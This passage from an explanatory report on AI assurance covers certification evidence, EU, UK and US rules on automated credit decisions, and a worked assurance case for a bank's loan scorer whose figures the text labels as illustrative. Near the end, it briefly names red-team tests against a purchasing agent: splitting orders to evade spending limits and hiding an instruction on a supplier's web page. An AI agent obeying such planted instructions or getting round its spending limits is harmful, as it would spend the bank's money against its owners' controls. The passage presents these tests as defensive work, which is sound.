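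Results for ISO 9001 certification of quality management are also fairly encouraging. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (David Levine and Michael Toffel, 2010) compared certified companies in California with similar uncertified ones. The certified companies were more likely to survive, and their sales, staff numbers and average pay grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

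Neither study assigned certificates at random, so part of the difference may exist because well-run companies are more likely to seek certification. A certificate that merely identifies well-run companies is still useful to a buyer. But survival and sales don't measure how good a product is, and an average over many companies is weak evidence about one loan scorer. The studies support treating a certificate as a modest point in a supplier's favour, but not as a substitute for a test.

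### Remedies and their limits

The Gujarat reform suggests a stronger form of independence than a rule against conflicts of interest. A regulator, or a group of banks that buy similar systems, could keep a list of approved assessors, assign one to each supplier and pay a flat fee from a common fund. A second assessor could then repeat a random fifth of the tests. This would cost more than letting suppliers choose their own assessors, and somebody would have to manage the fund, but assessors would no longer benefit from being known as lenient.

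An independent assessor also needs access to the system. Without it, the assessor can only check whether the supplier's own report is consistent. Suppliers have legitimate reasons to protect their models and their customers' personal data, but they don't always have to hand these over. An assessor could send test cases to the supplier and watch it run them on the version customers use, or work on the supplier's premises, but should choose the cases either way.

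Britain has considered how to improve the assessors. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market and values the market at about £1.01 billion in 2024. Independent third-party firms make up a relatively small part of it. The department thinks the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes barriers to the adoption of AI. These figures don't measure the quality of the assurance, and a government that wants the industry to grow has to take care that companies don't attract customers by making assessments too easy to pass.

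To improve quality, the roadmap mainly proposed working towards professional certification or registration for people who assess AI, starting with a code of ethics and a skills framework. It also planned to work on assessors' access to information and to set up an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. A professional register could help a bank avoid an assessor who doesn't understand confidence intervals, and a professional body could expel a member who files false reports. Gujarat's auditors already faced rules on both competence and false reporting, so a register would probably work better if somebody also rechecked its members' results. GOV.UK now labels the roadmap as a publication of the 2024 to 2026 Starmer government, which has left office, so the plans aren't necessarily current policy.

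The most direct way to address the difference between a company and its systems is to test the systems themselves. Gray Swan's tracker shows that an outside firm can run the same test on many developers' models and publish the results, including bad ones. The bank would still have to test its own agent and make someone responsible for repeating the test.

A public register would make it harder to hide unfavourable results. To be useful, it would have to list each certificate's scope, software version, limits and measured results, and keep entries for withdrawn certificates. A register that lists only current passes would let a supplier fail three assessments, pass a fourth and look the same as one that passed the first time. Suppliers would resist publishing their failures, and a voluntary register probably couldn't make them.

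### The argument for independent certification

Papakonstantinou and colleagues accept much of this criticism and conclude that AI needs better certification. Their paper, which the Digital Trust Council published in July 2026, starts from the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons". If buyers can't tell good products from bad ones, they discount every seller's claims, and a company that spends money on quality can't charge more for it. Publishing a system's weaknesses may not help, because competitors and opposing lawyers can use what the company discloses, while a rival that publishes nothing avoids that risk.

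The researchers compare ten instruments, from UNESCO's ethics guidance to companies' own tools. ISO/IEC 42001 scores well for independent assurance and coverage of the life cycle, but is rated "none" for attention to real-world impact and for giving the market a useful signal. None of the ten requires evidence that a system benefits the people it serves. The scores are the researchers' own judgements, but the low score for impact fits what an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor has to check.

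The paper proposes a certificate with several levels. Every certified system would have to meet basic requirements on governance and risk, and higher levels would require stronger evidence of good outcomes. Assessors would examine the system in use, including the people and procedures around it, and their results would have to be comparable. One model is LEED, the American rating for green buildings, which doesn't require a building to perform perfectly on every criterion. That flexibility would be dangerous when assessing bias if excellent documentation could make up for a large gap between women and men. The proposed minimum requirements on risk could prevent this, but the paper doesn't set a limit on the gap.

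Papakonstantinou and colleagues answer the objection that companies can't yet produce the necessary evidence. They point out that leading AI developers already have test results, monitoring logs and incident records, so the main task is to standardise and verify them. This is a good answer for large developers, but it is less convincing for a small company whose CV tool doesn't record applicants' sex or age, because the company would have to start collecting that data before anyone could verify it.

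Another objection is that elected governments, not private certifiers, should set these rules. The paper answers that law should set the minimum, standards should turn it into technical requirements, and certifiers should check whether systems meet them. It cites a Connecticut law from June 2026 that creates a pilot programme for independent organisations to assess whether AI systems meet the state's safety and governance objectives. This arrangement could take the choice of limits away from suppliers if the state's objectives are specific enough. An objective requiring only that bias be "appropriately managed" would leave that choice to the supplier or the certifier.

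The researchers also acknowledge that the industry could capture its certifiers. They want certifiers to disclose their methods and conflicts of interest, accept outside oversight, and be reviewed regularly to see whether different certifiers reach consistent results. A reviewer could give two certifiers the same loan scorer without telling either about the other, much as Gujarat's engineers repeated the auditors' readings. If one passed it and the other failed it, buyers would have reason to doubt the certificates as well as the scorer.

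Perhaps the most practical objection, according to Papakonstantinou and colleagues, is that buyers may not care about certification, because many choose on price, speed or brand. They reply that certification has to become part of purchasing rules, insurance prices and investors' checks. SOC 2 security reports spread this way when large customers began to demand them, though no law required them. This shows that buyers can make a voluntary assessment nearly compulsory, but it does not show that the reports made software more secure. If banks required an AI certificate without reading the report behind it, suppliers would have a strong reason to get one and little reason to choose a demanding assessor.

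## What evidence should an organisation hold before it deploys?

A bank keeps its legal duties even when its supplier holds a certificate. If it lets a credit-scoring system refuse loans, it must have a legal ground for doing so, assess the effects on applicants, and give the people it refuses a way to object. It also needs evidence that the system works on its own applicants, although the law is much less specific about that.

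### Automated decisions under EU data-protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A bank can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the applicant has explicitly consented. A bank relying on a contract or on consent must let applicants obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

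A lender would probably rely on the contract exception, but it is hard to show that automating the decision is necessary. If a bank's officers handled every application last year, the bank has to explain why automatic refusals are now necessary and not just cheaper.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) interpreted Article 22 broadly in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied negative information about a woman to a lender, which refused her a loan. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It argued that the lenders made the decisions.

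The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision, because a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. On a narrower reading, the rules would not have covered SCHUFA, and the lender couldn't have explained a score it hadn't calculated. The court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the applicant never invokes it.

A supplier that calculates scores itself and sends them to the bank may therefore be making automated decisions too. The ruling also makes it risky to rely on an officer's signature. If officers overrode only six of last year's 20,000 low scores, the bank would struggle to argue that people made those decisions.

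Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. Such processing includes extensive automated evaluation that leads to significant decisions, so a bank that automates refusals already needs an assessment. The assessment must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them.

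### Deployers' duties under the AI Act

Credit scoring is a high-risk use, so further duties apply from 2 December 2027. *Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, requires the bank to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The bank must also ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative, and tell applicants that it uses the system. If it has reason to think the scorer presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authority. The bank can meet the general duty to monitor the system by complying with financial rules on internal governance.

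Article 27 also requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. According to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a copy of the amended text, the duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses a high-risk system for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A private bank that provides no public services therefore needs the assessment for its loan-scoring system but not for its CV-screening tool.

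The assessment describes how, when and how often the bank will use the scorer, whom it will affect, the specific risks of harm, the human oversight, and what the bank will do if harm occurs. A bank could complete every part without measuring an error rate. The bank sends the results to the market surveillance authority and can refer to its data protection assessment where the two overlap.

A deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on the scorer, substantially modifies it, or turns a general-purpose model into a credit scorer. The bank must then carry out the conformity assessment itself. The original provider must help with documents and technical access, unless that provider had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. A bank that builds a scorer on a chatbot whose terms forbid this could therefore have a provider's duties but no right to the documents it needs.

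### The United Kingdom, California and Colorado

Britain relaxed its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations can now make significant automated decisions on most ordinary legal grounds if they provide safeguards, although stricter rules remain for sensitive data such as ethnic origin. A decision counts as automated if no person had a meaningful part in it.

California's rules apply from 1 January 2027 to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, points out that many systems may fall outside the rules because the underlying privacy law is limited. That law exempts personal information covered by federal financial-privacy law, so the rules will affect the bank's CV tool more than its loan scorer. An employer may not have to offer an opt-out from a hiring tool that works for its purpose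 and does not unlawfully discriminate, but the employer would need test results to show both.

Colorado repealed its 2024 AI act before it took effect. That act would have required impact assessments and reasonable care to prevent discrimination by algorithms, and a company could have used compliance with ISO/IEC 42001 as part of its defence. As the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains, the new law replaces the assessments and the duty of care with duties to inform people.

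The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) gives certificates no legal role. It also voids contract terms that would protect the bank or the supplier from paying for its own part in unlawful discrimination, so a supplier's promise to cover the bank's losses is a poor substitute for testing.

Colorado's law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted that a lawsuit by xAI could delay it, but Zweifel-Keegan still gave the January date on 20 November. The state was still revising its detailed rules in October. According to the US Chamber of Commerce, which wants a longer delay, the attorney general has said he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt (Crenshaw, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making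 Technology Act*, 2026).

| Law | When it covers a loan refusal | What the bank owes the applicant | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The decision is solely automated, or a score largely determines it | Human intervention and a chance to comment and contest | Now |
| UK data-protection law | No person had a meaningful part in the decision | Information, human intervention and a chance to comment and contest | Now |
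| California's rules | Technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement, and no exemption applies | Advance notice, information on request, and an opt-out or a human appeal | 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado's law | The output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome | Advance notice, an explanation within 30 days, correction of wrong data, and human review where commercially reasonable | 1 January 2027 |
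| EU AI Act | The bank uses a high-risk scorer, even if an officer decides | Notice that it uses the system, and an explanation on request | 2 December 2027 |

None of these laws sets a maximum error rate or a maximum gap between groups, so the bank has to choose its own limits and be able to defend them.

### An assurance case for automatic refusals

Suppose the bank's supplier holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The bank wants version 4.2 of the scorer to refuse personal loans of up to €20,000 automatically when an applicant's score is below 0.30. Officers would decide the other applications. The bank's assurance case covers only this use and rests on four claims. The limits and results below are invented for illustration, and another lender could reasonably choose different limits.

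| Claim | What the certificate contributes | Results needed from the supplier | The bank's own test and limit | Who accepts the remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scorer is accurate enough here | Evidence that the supplier manages testing, if it adopted the relevant controls | Error rates for version 4.2 at a cut-off of 0.30, with sample sizes | It refuses at most 4% of past borrowers who repaid | Chief risk officer |
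| Group differences are justified and within limits | Evidence that the supplier considered effects on groups | The same error rates for each group, and the inputs behind any gap | The gap between women and men is at most 1.5 percentage points | The board's risk committee, with legal advice |
| Refused applicants can get a real review | Very little, because the bank runs the review | The main factors behind each refusal, in a form reviewers can use | Reviewers reverse at least 75% of planted wrong refusals | Head of lending |
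| The bank will notice and correct faults | Evidence that the supplier has a process for correcting problems | Known faults, past incidents and planned updates | Staff find a planted fault within three working days | Chief operating officer |

The person who accepts a risk must be free to say no, so a project manager whose bonus depends on the launch is a poor choice. If the bank can't support one of the claims, it can still give its officers the score as advice, but it would then need evidence about the decisions they make with it.

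### Accuracy on the bank's own applicants

The bank runs the scorer on the records of 6,000 past borrowers who repaid, using only records that the supplier did not use in training. The scorer would have refused 198 of them, or 3.3%. The 95% interval is about 2.8% to 3.8%, which is entirely below the 4% limit.

The bank had already accepted all of these borrowers. To learn about other applicants, it can run the scorer for three months while officers decide as usual without seeing the scores. Suppose the scorer would have refused 5,000 applicants in that time, and the officers lend to 400 of them. If the bank follows those 400 loans and nearly all are repaid, the scorer would have turned away good customers. This result may take a year or more, so the chief risk officer has to accept that uncertainty at launch.

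The trial can also reveal rare technical failures, such as scoring one applicant using another's records. If staff check 3,000 scored applications for such failures and find none, the rule of three puts the rate below about 1 in 1,000.

### Differences between groups

The 6,000 borrowers were 3,000 women and 3,000 men. The scorer would have refused 117 of the women (3.9%) and 81 of the men (2.7%). The gap is only 1.2 points, but reliable women would have been 44% more likely than reliable men to be refused. The interval for the gap runs from about 0.3 to 2.1 points, so the bank can't claim that it is within its limit of 1.5 points.

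The bank therefore lowers the cut-off for automatic refusal to 0.20 and tests again on a different 6,000 borrowers. This time the scorer wrongly refuses 54 of 3,000 women (1.8%) and 45 of 3,000 men (1.5%). The interval for the gap runs from 0.3 points in women's favour to 0.9 points against them, which is within the limit. The overall rate of wrongful refusal also falls, to 1.65%.

Making the scorer fairer cuts automatic refusals from 20,000 to 12,000 a year, so officers have 8,000 more files to read. At 15 minutes each, that is 2,000 hours of work, more than one full-time job. The officers may also treat women and men differently, so the bank has to compare the final decisions for women and men as well as the scorer's.

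A gap within the limit still needs a justification, because discrimination law contains no general allowance for gaps of up to 1.5 points. Suppose the remaining gap comes mainly from an input that records how long applicants have held their current job. The bank can ask the supplier to remove that input and measure how much less accurate the predictions become. If accuracy hardly changes, the bank has little reason to keep the input.

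The bank should repeat the comparison for other groups where it lawfully can. EU law allows it to use data on ethnic origin to look for bias under strict conditions, but generally forbids using the same data to decide on loans.

### A real review for refused applicants

Colorado's definition of meaningful human review would make a good specification anywhere. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision, consider the relevant available evidence, and not default to the system's output. They must also have enough information to understand the output's limitations and the main factors behind it. If the supplier treats those factors as a trade secret, as SCHUFA did, the bank can't provide such a review and shouldn't automate the refusals.

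To test the reviewers, the bank plants 150 wrong refusals in their normal work. If they reverse 126 of them (84%), the 95% interval is about 77% to 89%, all of it above the 75% minimum. The bank also asks 20 people to pose as refused applicants and try to get a review within ten working days. If six of them never reach a reviewer, the process fails, even if the reviewers are accurate.

Even a good review process corrects few mistakes if few people use it. Suppose 60,000 creditworthy people apply to a bank for a loan each year, and its scoring system wrongly refuses 1.65% of them, or 990. If one in ten of those people asks for a review, and reviewers correct 84% of the errors they see, about 83 people get their loan and about 900 don't. The review process protects an individual's right to object, but the bank can't use it to excuse a high error rate.

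### Noticing and correcting faults

The certificate is most useful for this claim, because auditors check that the supplier investigates problems and corrects their causes. But a fault can also arise in the bank's own forms or data feeds, which the supplier's auditors never see.

At 12,000 a year, the scorer refuses about 48 people each working day. Staff compare 20 of those refusals, chosen at random, with the applicants' original documents. Suppose a broken feed starts deleting some applicants' salaries and causes 5% of refusals. If staff recognise every such case they see, the chance that they find at least one on the first day is

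1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

By the end of the third day, the probability is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. By then the scorer will have refused about 144 people, about seven of them because of the fault. The bank can rehearse its response by planting the fault in a test copy of the scorer. The rehearsal should continue until staff have stopped the scorer, used the logs to list everyone affected, and prepared corrected decisions.

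Under the AI Act, the bank must normally keep the scorer's logs for at least six months. That may be too short, because applicants can complain later and repayment takes years to observe. Colorado requires records to be kept for at least three years. The contract should require the supplier to report faults it finds in the scorer at other lenders, because a problem may appear among their applicants first.

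### How to read the certificate

Suppose the supplier sends the bank this invented certificate:

| Entry | On the certificate | What the bank should notice |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | A certification body, not ISO | The bank should ask the body itself whether the certificate is valid |
| Accreditation | The mark of a national accreditation body | The accreditation must cover ISO/IEC 42001, not only information security |
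| Scope | "Development of credit and fraud software, Dublin" | The scorer seems to be included, but the team that retrains it works in Kraków |
| Version | "Statement of applicability, version 3" | This is the version of a document about controls, not of the scorer |
| Dates | Issued 1 February 2026, expires 31 January 2029 | Version 4.2 came out in September 2026, so no auditor has yet seen its records |
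| Exclusions | None listed | They are in the statement of applicability, which the bank has to request |

The version entry is easy to misread. A management-system certificate doesn't normally name a software release, so 4.2 may not appear on it. A product certificate or test report should identify the exact version, and if it names 4.1, the bank needs to know what changed in 4.2.

The entry on scope could matter more than it seems. If the Kraków team chooses the training data and runs the bias tests, the auditors may have examined good procedures in Dublin that don't govern that work. The bank can ask the certifier whether the audit covered the Kraków team. If it did not, the certificate is almost no evidence for the first two claims.

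### When to test again

The bank should decide before launch which events will reopen the case, because afterwards there will be pressure to treat every change as minor.

| Event | What the bank repeats |
|---|---|
| A new or retrained model | A comparison with the old version, then the tests of accuracy and group differences if decisions change |
| A new population, such as students | Both tests on those applicants, before any automatic refusals |
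| A changed cut-off | Both tests at the new cut-off |
| A new data source or application form | Checks on the inputs, and the planted-fault test |
| Fewer reviewers, or many more requests | The planted-refusal test at the new workload |
| A sharp rise in unemployment | The accuracy test, because old repayment records may no longer predict new ones |
| A monitored figure outside its limit | The tests of the affected claim, with automatic refusals suspended |
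| A suspended certificate or a narrower scope | A review of whatever the case takes from the certificate |
| Twelve months without any of these | All the tests |

Not every update needs months of work. The bank can run the old and new versions on the same 10,000 recent applications and count the decisions that differ. If 12 differ, an officer can read them all. If 600 differ, the bank should repeat the full tests. It should also count the differences by group, since even a small number could mostly affect older applicants.

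The bank can do this only if it knows about the update. Colorado requires developers to tell deployers about updates likely to have a material effect on a system's performance, including changes to default settings, but only "within a reasonable time", which could be after the new version has started refusing people. The contract should therefore set a fixed notice period, such as 30 days. If the bank changes the system itself, it should check whether the change is large enough to make the bank the provider under the AI Act.

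### Less evidence for an email sorter, more for a spending agent

Suppose the bank also buys a tool that sorts customers' emails by department. A mistake usually causes a day's delay, and Colorado's law excludes such routine sorting unless it materially influences an important decision. One page of evidence could be enough. Staff check 300 emails, and the tool sends 285 (95%) to the right department, with an interval of about 92% to 97%. Someone is responsible for complaints and can switch the tool off.

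The bank should still look at which 15 emails were misrouted. If they include all five reports of stolen cards, the tool isn't low-stakes for those customers, and such messages need a separate route.

The bank needs much more evidence before it deploys an agent that orders office equipment with the bank's money, even though Article 22 wouldn't normally apply because the agent makes no decisions about people. The claim about group differences is largely irrelevant. The bank instead has to show that the agent can't exceed its budget, pays only approved suppliers, and buys what staff requested.

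If the payment software limits the agent to €500 per order and €1,000 per day, and staff check all orders within two working days, a fault could cost about €2,000 before anyone notices. Testers should try to break these limits, for example by requesting a €2,000 machine that the agent could buy as four €500 orders, or by hiding an instruction on a supplier's web page. They should also check which orders the bank can cancel, because some purchases can't be refunded.

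If the bank later wanted to raise the daily limit to €50,000, the same two-day delay would expose it to a loss of €100,000. It would need many more test orders, faster checks, or a person to approve each large purchase before the agent pays.
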